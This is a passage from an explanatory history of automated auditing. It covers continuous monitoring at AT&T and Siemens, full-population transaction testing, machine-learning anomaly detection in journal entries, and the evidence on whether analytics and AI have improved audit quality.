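That prediction is rough. If the number of tapes per dataset normally varies from 1.8 to 2.8, the expected billing per tape ranges from about $29,100 to $45,300, and the auditors could miss the loss of a tenth of the calls. The ratio also changes when nothing is wrong. In the example, it is 2.7 for the regional Bell companies and 0.7 for independent ones, so a busy day at the independents would lower the average. Vasarhelyi suggested separate standards for each group. The auditors could also compare neighbouring stages, such as calls received and calls priced, which should agree much more closely.

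When a figure crossed its limit, the workstation displayed an alarm. Experience with the system persuaded Vasarhelyi that there should be four levels of alarm. The lowest concerned faults in the audit software, the second went to the managers who ran the billing, the third prompted the auditors to investigate, and the highest warned both auditors and top management of a crisis. Setting the limits was difficult because, he believed, most organisations did not have the data to know how much variation was normal.

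The team tested the prototype on two very large financial systems. Vasarhelyi gives no count of the errors it caught or the money it saved, so the trial shows that the design was feasible but not that it improved the audits. He reports that no single expert understood a whole billing system, and that the team had to gather its rules from manuals, charts, managers and auditors. Inexperienced auditors, who were used to working with a few days of data, at first looked only at the flowcharts and basic figures. Once users saw how the figures changed over time, they began asking for more analyses. Vasarhelyi also admitted that hardly anyone had checked whether the rules in the software were right.

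AT&T tested CPAS for four years but never put it into regular use, according to CFO's *The Never-Ending Audit* (2002). Vasarhelyi told the magazine that opponents in other departments had complained, "This is not auditing, it's monitoring".

### The Siemens pilot

The American internal IT audit department of Siemens, the German engineering group, also tried the idea. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2006, reprinted 2018), by Alles, Brennan, Vasarhelyi and colleagues, describes a system that ran on top of the company's enterprise software, the integrated programs that handle purchasing, sales and accounting. The audit system could read Siemens's settings and data but not change them.

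CPAS analysed totals from the billing process, while the Siemens system monitored controls. One control might be a setting that blocks payment of an invoice unless it matches an order and a record that the goods arrived. A monitoring program can read the setting regularly and raise an alarm if someone has switched it off. This check can confirm that the control is on, but not that the goods arrived.

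To automate the existing audit programme, the team had to turn written instructions into exact rules. "Check that the setting requires three matching documents" is easy to turn into a rule, while "consider whether access is appropriate" is not. Alles and colleagues concluded that people grossly underestimated how much audit work could be made exact enough to automate. However, many procedures mixed exact steps with judgement, so the team had to separate the two and redesign part of the audit.

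They also identified floods of alarms as a critical problem. If one faulty setting affects 400 user accounts, a simple system might send 400 warnings to the same auditor. The team's solution was to arrange alarms in a hierarchy and send each one to the person whose job it concerned. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* points out that too many false alarms can stop an internal audit department from working. Auditors can raise the threshold for an alarm, but then they will miss more real problems.

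In July 2008 Siemens announced a much larger project to monitor its purchases and payments. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) reported that it would draw on 1,300 business units in 190 countries, with data from 800 installations of SAP's enterprise software and 500 other systems. An executive at the audit software company ACL, who had a product to promote, suggested that continuous monitoring might have prevented the huge bribery scandal Siemens was then dealing with. Software could have flagged payments to unusual recipients, but someone senior and honest would still have had to act on the warnings.

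### Why outside auditors held back

CPAS and the Siemens pilot were both internal audit projects, run by auditors who work for the company whose systems they test. Outside auditors found it harder to get access. John Fogarty of Deloitte & Touche told CFO in 2002 that companies were rightly reluctant to install software without fully understanding its effects on their computers, and that they worried about security. A fault in an auditor's module could stop a company from sending bills. A dishonest manager could use the same concerns as an excuse to refuse access, and outside auditors would find it hard to tell whether the concerns were sincere.

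Data formats were a further obstacle. Fogarty said that large groups rarely ran a single version of one accounting system, so auditors could automate tests for some systems but not all. Deloitte had built a web tool that helped its auditors request data in a usable format and run ready-made tests on it. It was also experimenting with audit software inside an accounting package, which removed the need to convert the data, but only smaller firms could use that product. To test hundreds of clients continuously, a large firm would have had to connect to many different systems and update the connections whenever a client changed its software.

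Auditor independence was also a problem. Some advocates wanted audit software to stop a suspicious transaction or even shut down a system. Software that can block a payment is one of the company's controls, so an outside auditor who ran it would later have to judge their own work. Read-only access, like that at Siemens, reduces this problem but does not remove it if managers come to rely on the auditor's alarms instead of checking payments themselves.

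Brian Kinman of PricewaterhouseCoopers argued that nobody could audit a company in real time, because people make the necessary estimates afterwards. This is true of valuation, since software can't determine in March whether a hotel will pay its bill in April. But checking for duplicate payments doesn't depend on such estimates, so auditors can do it every night.

Even if auditors had solved these problems, someone would have had to pay for the service. A 1999 study by the Canadian and American accounting institutes, which Vasarhelyi, Alles and Kogan quote in *Principles of Analytic Monitoring* (2018), defined a continuous audit as one in which independent auditors report on events almost as they happen or shortly afterwards. The law required only an annual audit from most companies, and managers had little reason to buy extra opinions that might embarrass them. In *Feasibility and Economics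 of Continuous Assurance* (2002, reprinted 2018), Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi said that the spread of the idea would depend mainly on demand. Although they were among its leading supporters, they warned that continuous assurance might not be cost-effective and might not even need to be continuous.

Internal auditors could justify automation more easily because it saved their own time. An audit manager with a team of eight at the American electricity company AEP told CFO that he would rather send someone to investigate a new risk, such as data privacy, than repeat an audit of supplier payments that was unlikely to find much. AEP therefore used continuous auditing for low-risk areas, but the team needed about three years to achieve much, partly because it struggled to work out where to start.

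### How many companies used it

Surveys disagree widely about how common continuous auditing was. Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta (2012), in *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation*, compared their own results with those of three accounting firms:

| | PwC, 2006 | KPMG, 2010 | Grant Thornton, 2011 | Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully in place | 13% | 7% | 33% fully or partly | 21% |
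| Partly in place | 37% | 13% | (included above) | 22% |
| Planned | 31% | 3% | 67% planned or no plans | 16% |
| No plans | 19% | 77% | (included above) | 40% |

The 2006 survey encouraged supporters. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites it as a sign that the idea was moving from theory into practice. If every company that planned a system in 2006 had built one, about four-fifths of those surveyed would have been using continuous auditing. None of the later surveys found use close to that level. The surveys had different respondents, so they cannot show whether use rose or fell, but they suggest that many of the plans were never carried out.

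The 43% that Gonzalez and colleagues found is probably too high for companies in general. They sent their survey to 9,013 members of an accountants' association and received 210 usable replies, a response rate of 2.3%. They asked people to reply only if they knew about their company's actual or planned use of the technology, which would discourage replies from people at companies that had never considered it.

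Of the companies with a continuous auditing system fully or partly in place, only 13% ran it in real time, while 61% ran it monthly or quarterly. Internal auditors were in charge of the work at 77% of these companies. Among internal auditors more generally, use grew slowly. The Journal of Accountancy reported that 37% made at least moderate use of continuous auditing in 2006, and that the share had risen by seven percentage points by 2015.

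Internal auditors said they wanted more automation. In a survey of 858 senior audit professionals that CFO reported, 90% thought their organisations should automate tests of controls. However, one of the survey's two sponsors was ACL, which sold software, and agreeing with such a statement committed respondents to nothing. Gonzalez and colleagues asked companies without a system why they had no plans for one. The most common answer, from 76%, was that they had not looked into it, while 17% said they lacked the money and only 8% said they did not expect much benefit.

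## Testing every transaction, 2012 to 2026

Full-population testing, or 100% testing, lets an auditor test a whole year's records without the live connection that continuous auditing needed. The company exports its ledger after the year end, and the auditor runs software on the copy. According to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), such analysis spread over the previous decade as more companies kept detailed electronic records and powerful tools became easier to obtain. Auditors used it mainly to identify risks, but increasingly also to test balances, most often revenue and receivables, stock, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments.

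Adewole (2026), in *Testing Every Transaction Changes the Audit*, describes sampling as a practical limit on what people could test in the time available, not an ideal. This is fair for work that software can do, such as comparing two files, but a person still has to spend time getting a customer's reply or looking inside a warehouse.

### Matching every sale

Suppose the furniture maker recorded 12,000 sales in the year. The auditor obtains separate files of customers' orders, dispatch notes, invoices and cash receipts, and links them by order number. For each sale, the software checks that the order, dispatch note and invoice show the same customer and quantity, that the quantity times the agreed price equals the amount in the ledger, and that the goods left the warehouse in the right year. It then looks for a cash receipt for the same amount.

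Any sale that fails a check is an exception. The £12,000 sale to the hotel on 28 March passes every check except the last, because the hotel has 30 days to pay. If sales are steady and every customer takes 30 days, about 1,000 of the 12,000 sales will be unpaid at the year end. The auditor can look for those payments in April or ask the customers for confirmations.

The match lists every invoice with the wrong quantity, however few there are. But it compares the company's records only with each other, and each question about revenue also needs evidence from elsewhere:

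| Question | What a clean match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sale take place? | The order, dispatch note and invoice agree | Whether the customer exists and received the goods |
| Is the amount right? | Quantity times price equals the ledger entry | Whether a side agreement lets the customer return the goods |
| Is it in the right year? | The recorded dispatch date is in the year | Whether someone changed the date |
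| Will the customer pay? | Which customers have paid already | Whether the others can |
| Are any sales missing? | Every dispatch note has an invoice | Whether goods left without a dispatch note |

At McKesson & Robbins, all four files would have matched because the brothers produced the paperwork for both sides of every sale. Cash receipts are the best of the four if the auditor gets them directly from the bank, but they can still mislead, as McKesson's receipts from imaginary customers would have.

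Some firms asked the PCAOB whether matching a whole population and finding no exceptions would be enough evidence. The PCAOB declined to make a general rule. It said an auditor who has matched every quantity invoiced to the quantity shipped may still need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts.

The sampling calculation then applies as before. If the auditor checks 59 of the 12,000 sales against reliable outside evidence and finds them all genuine, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 12,000 are false. The full match shows that all 12,000 sets of records agree, but only the 59 outside checks provide direct evidence that the sales are real.

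### Rules and anomaly scores

Matching is a rule-based test, because the auditor decides in advance what a correct record looks like. Such a test can find only the kinds of problem its author thought of. In anomaly detection, software works out what is usual in a ledger and scores each entry by how far it departs from that. The scores might reveal something nobody expected, but an unusual entry is often correct, and a well-disguised false one may look ordinary.

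*Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on an artificial ledger for a garden tool trader. The researchers had made 573 of its 51,076 journal entries anomalous, for example by changing the user or the account. Four rules picked out the 1,000 largest entries, cash payments above €1,500, entries recorded ten or more days late, and entries made at weekends or outside working hours.

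The rules flagged all 573 anomalies, but only because the researchers had planted them all among the entries the rules select. The rules also flagged 10,019 normal entries, so about one flag in 18 was correct.

### How a neural network scores an entry

One of the methods in the comparison was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each entry and then tries to rebuild it. It worked as follows:

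1. The researchers joined the two or three lines of each journal entry into a single row.
2. They turned the row into 92 numbers. Each account, user and tax rate had its own column, with a 1 if it applied and a 0 if not. They scaled the amount, and the delay before someone recorded the entry, to lie between 0 and 1.
3. The network passed these numbers through layers of 36, 18, 9, 6 and finally 3 numbers, then back out through the same sizes to 92. Each layer combined the numbers from the one before it using adjustable weights.
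4. During training, a program repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the 92 numbers that went in and the 92 that came out.
5. The difference that remained for each entry was its anomaly score. The researchers flagged the 1% of entries with the highest scores.

Three numbers cannot hold everything about an entry, so the network relies on combinations that recur, such as a particular expense account with a particular tax rate. It therefore rebuilds rare combinations less accurately than common ones. In an invented example with three columns, an ordinary entry goes in as (1, 0, 0.20) and comes out as (0.9, 0.1, 0.25). Its score is the average of the squared differences, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0025, which is 0.0075. If an entry by an unexpected user goes in as (1, 0, 0.20) and comes out as (0.2, 0.7, 0.30), its score is 0.38, about 50 times higher.

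The autoencoder missed more of the 573 anomalies than it found, partly because the threshold flagged only the top 1% of the 51,076 entries, or 511. Even if every flag had been correct, the network would have missed at least 62 anomalies. An auditor who sets such a threshold decides how many entries to flag without knowing how many are wrong.

An isolation forest did better. This method splits the ledger at random, again and again, until each entry is alone, and treats entries that end up alone after few splits as anomalous. Gronewald and colleagues combined it with the rules in two ways:

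| Method | Entries flagged | Anomalies caught, of 573 | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules | 10,592 | 573 | 5% |
| Entries flagged by both the rules and the forest | 1,768 | 554 | 31% |
| Forest that also used the rules' results as inputs | 2,454 | 573 | 23% |

The last method would cut the work by more than three-quarters compared with the rules, without missing any anomalies. But the forest was trained on data from a simple artificial company, where every anomaly matched at least one rule. Its inputs included the rules' results, which therefore provided strong clues that auditors would not have with a real fraud.

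Marco Schreyer and colleagues introduced autoencoders for journal entries in *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017). They tested the method on two real accounting datasets with planted anomalies. Their best F1 scores were 32.93 and 16.95 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. If the two shares were equal, a score of 33 would mean that each was about a third. Auditors and forensic accountants nevertheless found the flagged entries relevant enough to follow up.

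### What the first hundred flags contain

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five kinds of anomaly in the ledgers of four real companies and ranked the entries using nine methods. They then examined the 100 highest-scoring entries, which may be all an audit team has time to check.

On the largest ledger, with 279,975 lines, an autoencoder and two related methods each averaged 98 anomalies in their top 100 lines. At least 95 of the 98 were lines posted to an account the company had never used before. A method that measures each line's distance from its nearest neighbours found only 34 anomalies, but of more than one kind.

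The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had made up a new account number for each of these 336 anomalies, so a simple rule that lists accounts used only once would have found them all. None of the nine methods was good at finding a new account number on the other side of an entry, where the best result on any ledger was 15%. The results differed because, when preparing the data, the researchers gave every account its own column but described rare accounts on the other side only by how often they appeared.

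A second test used an artificial ledger of 102,429 entries, of which 850 were anomalous. In the rankings from five of the methods, at least 96 of the top 100 entries were legitimate and merely involved rarely used accounts. Nearly all the anomalous weekend entries ranked below every method's top 1,000.

The methods also failed on payments that referred to an unrelated transaction, because they assessed each record separately. The nearest-neighbour method ranked the highest of these payments 4,641st, and even a model trained on labelled examples ranked none in its top 1,000. When the researchers compared each payment with the transaction it referred to, all 20 appeared in the top 1,000. As with the split purchases that Vasarhelyi described, the evidence was in how the records related to each other.

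Gronewald and colleagues also simulated an auditor who reviews 25 entries at a time and tells the software which are wrong. On the artificial ledger, this raised the average number of anomalies found in 100 reviews from 40 to 68, but the number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. The software mostly learned to find more anomalies of the kinds the auditor had already seen. An audit team that judged such a tool by its share of correct flags could therefore become more confident in it while it kept missing the same kinds of error.

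### Reading whole sets of documents

Matching and anomaly scores need data in tables, but much audit evidence is in documents. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence*, Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026) used an AI service from the data company Snowflake to read 500 PDF credit card statements. Auditors trained it on 20 statements by writing a question for each field, such as "What is the minimum payment due?", and supplying the correct answers. The service then extracted the minimum payment, due date and balance from all 500 statements, and another program compared them with the card company's internal records.

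The comparison found six discrepancies, two for each field. Auditors confirmed that all six were real differences between what the company had told its customers and what its records showed.

Vasudevan and Natarajan reported an extraction accuracy of 1.00, but auditors had checked only 20 statements by hand. If those were a random sample and contained no errors, almost 14% of all statements could still have been misread, at 95% confidence. The comparison with internal records is better evidence, because a misread balance would normally differ from the internal record and cause a false alarm, and the 500 statements produced no false alarms.

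The software also gave each answer a confidence score, which averaged 0.675 for due dates. If that were the probability of a correct answer, about 160 of the 500 dates would have been wrong. Auditors can perhaps use such scores to decide what to review first, but not to estimate how many errors remain.

All the statements came from one card issuer and had almost the same layout. Most were digital files, and the trial did not measure accuracy on scanned paper. A more basic limit is that card companies generate statements from their own systems. If the system charged the wrong interest, the same wrong balance would appear in both the system and the statement, and the comparison would not detect the error.

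Vasudevan and Natarajan's estimate of the savings also leaves out the cost of investigating exceptions. They put the cost of manual testing at $127,500 a year, assuming three auditors each spend 15 minutes on every sampled statement. With one auditor per statement, it would be $42,500. They put the running cost of the software at up to $5,000 a year for 100,000 statements. At the pilot's rate of six exceptions in 500 statements, the software would flag 1,200 a year. Spending 15 minutes on each, at their rate of $85 an hour, would add $25,500. The software would still be cheaper, but by much less than the $122,500 a year they calculate.

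### How much full coverage reduces audit risk

Vasudevan and Natarajan say that testing the whole population significantly reduces audit risk by eliminating sampling bias. Whether it does depends on how much of the risk came from sampling. Let *s* be the chance that the sample contains none of the bad items, and *r* the chance that the auditor fails to recognise them when they are there. The auditor succeeds only by avoiding both failures, so the chance of missing the problem is

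1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)

Testing every record reduces *s* to zero and leaves *r*. Three invented cases show how much the benefit varies:

| | Sampling failure *s* | Recognition failure *r* | Chance of a miss with a sample | Chance of a miss with every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare error, easy to recognise | 50% | 1% | 50.5% | 1% |
| Common error, harder to recognise | 5% | 20% | 24% | 20% |
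| Perfect forgery | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The claim is wrong about audits in general, but it is reasonable for the first case, which resembles the card statements. If 20 of 100,000 statements had the wrong balance, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about 90% of the time, while a reliable comparison of every statement would find them.

Full testing can increase the risk if it replaces a careful check with a simpler one. An auditor reading 60 contracts may notice an odd clause that a program comparing three fields does not detect. In the second case, if switching to the software raised *r* from 20% to 30%, the chance of a miss would rise from 24% to 30%, despite complete coverage.

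Auditors still need performance materiality when they test every transaction. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards Britain adapts, explains why in its *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023). A test of all recorded items may not address every question about a balance, and the small misstatements that remain can add up to a large one.

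### Fifty thousand exceptions

Suppose a large company records 10 million entries a year, of which 100 are fraudulent. A test catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest entries. That error rate is optimistic. The best combined method on the garden-tool ledger wrongly flagged 3.7%, which would mean about 370,000 false alarms here.

Even if the test wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest entries, the auditor has 50,000 false alarms to investigate. Checking them at 15 minutes each takes 12,500 hours, or almost eight years for one person working 1,600 hours a year. Only 90 of the 50,090 flags are real, fewer than one in 500. For one flag in ten to be real, the test would have to produce no more than 810 false alarms, about one for every 12,000 honest entries.

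The test has still made the search much easier. A random sample of 60 from all 10 million entries would have a 0.06% chance of including a fraudulent one, compared with 10% for a random sample of 60 flagged entries. But even though 90 of the flagged entries are fraudulent, a sample of 60 would miss all of them nine times out of ten. An auditor who found no fraud in the sample could not conclude that the remaining flagged entries were legitimate.

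### Grouping, filtering and sampling exceptions

Auditors can reduce the work by grouping exceptions that share a cause. In an example from the PCAOB, customers' payments differ from their invoices because the contracts allow for changes in exchange rates. If that explains 40,000 of the 50,090 flags, auditors can check the explanation once and then examine the remaining 10,090, which would take about 2,500 hours.

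This assumes that all the items in the group have the same cause. Someone could hide a theft among them by taking a few pounds from each foreign payment. The auditor can reduce that risk by having the software recalculate every payment at the exchange rate for that day and keep any that still disagree.

In *Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to group transactions automatically, using 238,894 payments by the city of Philadelphia and 72,814 by Chicago. The network placed similar payments close together and learned up to 128 points that each represented a group. An auditor could examine an example from each group to cover all the main types of payment. However, a false payment made to resemble genuine ones would fall into their group, and the auditor would probably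 examine a genuine one instead. The auditor also could not use the usual formulas to calculate an upper limit for the misstatement, because the payments are not chosen at random.

Filtering narrows the test so that it flags fewer items. The auditor might ignore differences below £100, assuming that small differences are harmless. If this removes 30,000 flags averaging £90 each, the auditor has ignored £2.7 million, more than twice the materiality threshold at Zotefoams. HealthSouth's staff relied on such a filter when they kept their false additions small.

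The IAASB allows auditors to refine a test if they misunderstood the business or defined the test badly. It does not accept narrowing a test to save work, to get the same number of exceptions as last year, or to hide the effects of data known to be poor. Narrowing a test to save work may be hard to tell from a legitimate refinement, since both reduce the number of exceptions. A reviewer can judge a change better if the auditor wrote down the reason for it before seeing the new total.

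Auditors may also test a sample of the exceptions if it gives a reasonable basis for a conclusion about all of them. If the exceptions differ widely, the IAASB suggests dividing them into more similar groups, for example by value or date. Suppose 80 of the 90 real frauds are among 2,000 flagged entries that staff made by hand at the year end. A random sample of 60 of these entries has a 91% chance of including at least one fraud, compared with 10% for a sample of 60 from the whole list. But the auditor has to choose the right group, and the other ten frauds are outside it.

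None of these methods deals with the ten fraudulent entries that the test never flagged. The IAASB says auditors need evidence about the unflagged items too, either from other audit work or from separate procedures.

### The American amendments

The PCAOB adopted new rules on technology-assisted analysis in June 2024. Its inspectors had found that some auditors did not properly evaluate the items their software flagged or the reliability of the data they put into it. Other auditors were reluctant to use such software because they were unsure what the standards allowed. The rules do not require auditors to use it. An investor group wanted the PCAOB to consider making certain tools compulsory, but the board said this was outside the scope of the project.

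Under the amendments, an auditor who flags items for investigation in a test of details should determine whether the items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. Several firms asked whether they had to examine every flagged item or could take a sample. The PCAOB left this to the auditor's judgement, but the work has to produce enough evidence to meet the purpose of the test. An auditor who has tested only selected items must also consider whether the rest of the account could contain a material misstatement, and do more work if there is a reasonable possibility that it does.

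The rule on data reliability covers information that a company receives from outside and passes to the auditor electronically, such as bank statements and customers' orders. Because the company could have changed this information, the auditor must find out where it came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls over how the company received, kept and processed it. Changing a date from the European to the American format is harmless, but deleting a customer's name or changing an amount may make the data unreliable.

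To test for changes, the auditor can compare the data with the version the company originally received or with information obtained directly from the outside source. Checking the version received would catch an employee who altered a figure after it arrived, but not a forgery that came from outside, like the false documents for Wirecard's escrow accounts. Going directly to the source is therefore safer when managers might be dishonest.

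Under the amendments, an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes "should achieve each objective of the procedure". For example, an auditor might analyze purchases to see how much the company paid to new suppliers, which helps to identify risks, and to match every order, invoice and payment, which tests whether the purchases are properly supported. If the auditor looked only at the supplier totals, the analysis would count towards the first purpose but not the second.

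The distinction between tests of details and analytical procedures matters most for significant risks, including fraud risks, because the PCAOB requires a test of details for these. Matching individual invoices can qualify, but comparing monthly revenue with a prediction is an analytical procedure and is not enough by itself. Some firms argued that software had made the two types of procedure harder to tell apart, since a program can predict the amount of every sale separately and add up the results. The PCAOB kept the two categories because it had found no analytical procedure in its research that would be sufficient alone for a significant risk, and the firms had not provided an example of one.

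The PCAOB set the amendments to take effect, subject to SEC approval, for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For companies that follow the calendar year, the first audit under the amendments covers 2026, and auditors will finish it in 2027.

### The international standard

The IAASB also tried to update ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence, but had not issued the revision when it published its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025). It had put a March 2024 draft on hold and moved the work into a wider project on audit evidence and how auditors respond to risk. The IAASB's 2023 guidance on exceptions is not binding, so in May 2025 the international rules were less specific than the American ones.

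One question for the project is whether to require auditors to consider if they need software to obtain enough evidence. Some audits clearly do need it. An auditor of a company that holds cryptocurrency may need a program that searches the public record of transactions, and the loan-loss estimates of a large bank may draw on too much data to test by hand. Another question is what the rules should cover, because auditors were unsure whether the IAASB's term "automated tools and techniques" included ordinary calculations in Excel.

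The IAASB said that audits using new technology still aim for reasonable assurance. It recognised that better tools may lead investors to expect more, but gave the issue a low priority.

### Why firms still take samples

The seven large British firms in the FRC's 2023 review had all invested in new tools and agreed that these would affect how much they relied on samples. Some had begun to replace samples with data analytics, most often for revenue, and one imagined a future in which sampling would be a last resort. Others still obtained most of their evidence from sampled tests of details. Even the more enthusiastic firms told the FRC they would still sample often, because many companies could not supply good enough data. Some firms also had trouble recruiting people with the right skills.

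The IAASB lists further obstacles. Privacy laws may restrict what data a company can hand over, and managers may worry about the security of data once it leaves their systems. Smaller audit firms usually buy their software, and the suppliers often don't disclose how it works. A firm may then struggle to show a regulator that the software works as intended, so some have been reluctant to buy it.

Full testing also depends on samples. The large firms expected to keep using them to test controls and to check whether a company's reports are reliable enough for the software to use. In an FRC example, an auditor checks 15 items to test whether a report is complete. If all 15 are correct, up to 18% of the items could still be wrong at 95% confidence. A program can then test every line of the report, but the evidence that the report is reliable still comes from those 15 items and any other evidence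 the auditor has.

Poor data can make a sample the better choice. Suppose a tenth of the furniture maker's 12,000 sales fail the match because customers pay several invoices with one transfer and do not quote the order numbers. Checking the 1,200 exceptions at 15 minutes each would take the auditor 300 hours. Checking a sample of 79 would take about 20 hours at the same rate, and would give an upper limit for the misstatement in the whole balance.

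## Whether analytics and AI have improved audits, 2017 to 2026

An audit firm can easily count the records its software has tested, but it is much harder to find out whether the software has made its auditors better at catching misstatements, because nobody has a list of the ones they missed.

### Why audit quality is hard to measure

If an auditor misses a misstatement and nobody else finds it, the audit looks like a good audit of accurate accounts. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures such as restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A restatement suggests that the original audit missed something, but the absence of one proves little, because the accounts may have been right or an error may still be undiscovered.

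Suppose that 1,000 companies prepare accounts and 100 of them make a material misstatement. Auditors catch 70 of these, and 10 of the remaining 30 later come to light and lead to restatements. Restatements could then fall by 5%, from 10 to an average of 9.5, for quite different reasons:

| What changes | Misstated before the audit | Caught by auditors | Published with the error | Restated later |
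|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Auditors catch more errors | 100 | 71.5 | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Companies make fewer errors | 95 | 66.5 | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Fewer missed errors come to light | 100 | 70 | 30 | 9.5 |

Auditors have improved only if they catch a larger share of errors. Restatements also fall when fewer missed errors come to light, which leaves investors worse off.

Better tools can increase restatements for a while. If new software finds a large error in last year's accounts, the company may have to correct those accounts. Errors can also take years to surface, so restatements are still weak evidence about the tools firms introduced in 2025 and 2026.

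Inspection grades are available sooner. A regulator's inspectors read the auditor's working papers and judge whether the work was good enough. They do not audit the company again, so an audit can earn a good grade even if the accounts contain a well-hidden fraud.

### How often auditors used analytics

Analytics can improve an audit only if the auditors use them. For *An Exploratory Study into the Use of Audit Data Analytics*, Eilifsen, Kinserdal and colleagues (2020) interviewed the heads of professional practice at five international accounting firms in Norway and surveyed 216 partners and managers about their use of analytics on 109 audits. Most thought analytics were useful, but they used them relatively little and rarely used the more advanced kinds.

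The heads of practice were very unsure how inspectors would respond to analytics, which could explain part of the gap between opinion and use. A team that doubts whether an inspector will accept a full match of sales and payments may run the software and then draw its usual sample, so the software only adds work.

The survey covers one country and relies on auditors' own accounts of what they did. It is also out of date as a guide to the largest firms. The British regulator, the FRC, said in its *Thematic Review* (2025) that some firms had routinely used analytics on journal entries and revenue for several years.

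### AI specialists and restatements

In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (2022), Fedyk, Hodson and Khimich tested whether audit firms that had hired more AI specialists went on to have fewer restatements among their clients, as a measure of audit quality. They used employees' résumés to estimate what share of each firm's staff worked on AI, with good coverage of the 36 largest firms.

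Clients of audit firms that invested more in AI were less likely to restate their accounts. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms differed) in recent AI investment was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement. If this is a proportional reduction, a group of clients that would have had 100 restatements had 95. If it means five percentage points, the effect is much larger. Material restatements, restatements involving revenue, and SEC investigations connected with restatements also became less common.

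A firm that can afford AI specialists may also be training its auditors better or dropping risky clients. Fedyk and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. Hiring software engineers and data analysts in general did not explain the result, and the pattern held at both the Big Four and smaller firms. The link was much weaker when they counted AI staff in each local office instead of across the whole firm. This fits the accounts of 17 partners at the eight largest American firms, who told them AI development was centralised.

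These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they can't rule out every other difference between firms that hired AI specialists and firms that did not. The data include thousands of audits, but hiring can be compared across only 36 large firms, and all the audits at one firm share its other strengths and weaknesses. The data also end in 2019, before auditors had today's language models, and they show whom a firm employed but not which audits used its tools.

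### A comparison of audit offices

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* reports a similar improvement using different measures. Audit offices that adopted AI gave more accurate opinions on whether clients could stay in business (going concern) and whether the clients' internal controls worked.

Going-concern opinions avoid part of the measurement problem because company failures are public. Researchers can count the failed companies that received no warning and the surviving ones that did. The second count is less reliable, since a company in danger may find a new lender and survive. The counts also don't cover most companies, which are not close to failure, or measure how well auditors spot false invoices.

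The two studies differ on jobs and fees. Fedyk and colleagues found that the same increase in AI investment was associated with 0.9% lower audit fees, and with 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four. The comparison of offices found more auditor jobs, especially at junior and middle levels, and no change in fees. It attributes the unchanged fees partly to the high initial cost of the technology. An office might hire people while it introduces new tools and need fewer later, but neither result proves this happened.

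The agreement on quality is more useful than either result alone, because errors in published accounts and warnings about failing companies reflect different parts of an auditor's work. In both cases, though, firms or offices chose whether to adopt AI, and the better ones may have chosen it more often.

### What the largest British firms measured

Audit firms could investigate how analytics and AI affect audits more directly than academics, since they can find out which teams used which tool. The FRC asked the six largest British firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they approved and monitored their automated tools. None had formal monitoring to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, and they usually did this to manage software licences. One firm compared use of certain tools with a target.

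The firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing the output with the expected result or reviewing the code. Such tests can show that a program matches invoices to payments correctly, but not whether audit teams investigate the exceptions properly or whether the program has replaced a check that would have found more. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations when approving it, while the others said they explained them in training and guidance.

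The FRC based its findings on what firms told it in the second quarter of 2024 and in later discussions. The firms planned to develop their monitoring, so some may have begun to measure the effect since then. The FRC encouraged them to measure it because the results would show which tools helped most and which were not having the desired effect.

A firm could work around the problem of unseen errors by planting known ones in a copy of a ledger. Some teams would audit the copy with the new tool and others without it, and the firm would compare how many errors each group found. The result would depend on how realistic the planted errors were, as it did in the journal-entry experiments.

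### What inspection grades can show

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 inspected audits. Inspectors judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, while the number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three. At the six largest firms, 83% needed no more than limited improvements, down from 86% a year earlier but up from 74% in 2021/22.

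Automated tools spread during those years, but under pressure from the FRC, the firms were also changing how they managed audit quality. The grades do not separate the effects of these two changes. The FRC also inspected only 19 or 20 audits at each of the four largest firms, so one audit could change a firm's score by about five percentage points.

Detecting a modest benefit would require a much larger comparison. Suppose a tool raised the share of satisfactory audits from 85% to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 680 audits that used the tool and 680 that did not. The FRC would take almost 12 years to inspect that many at its current rate.

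The most common problem area inspectors found was impairment, where a company has to decide whether an asset is worth less than its recorded value. They had findings on 49% of the audits where they examined it, usually because the auditor had not properly evaluated or challenged management's assumptions. An auditor cannot determine whether a forecast of next year's profits is too optimistic by using a program to match every invoice.

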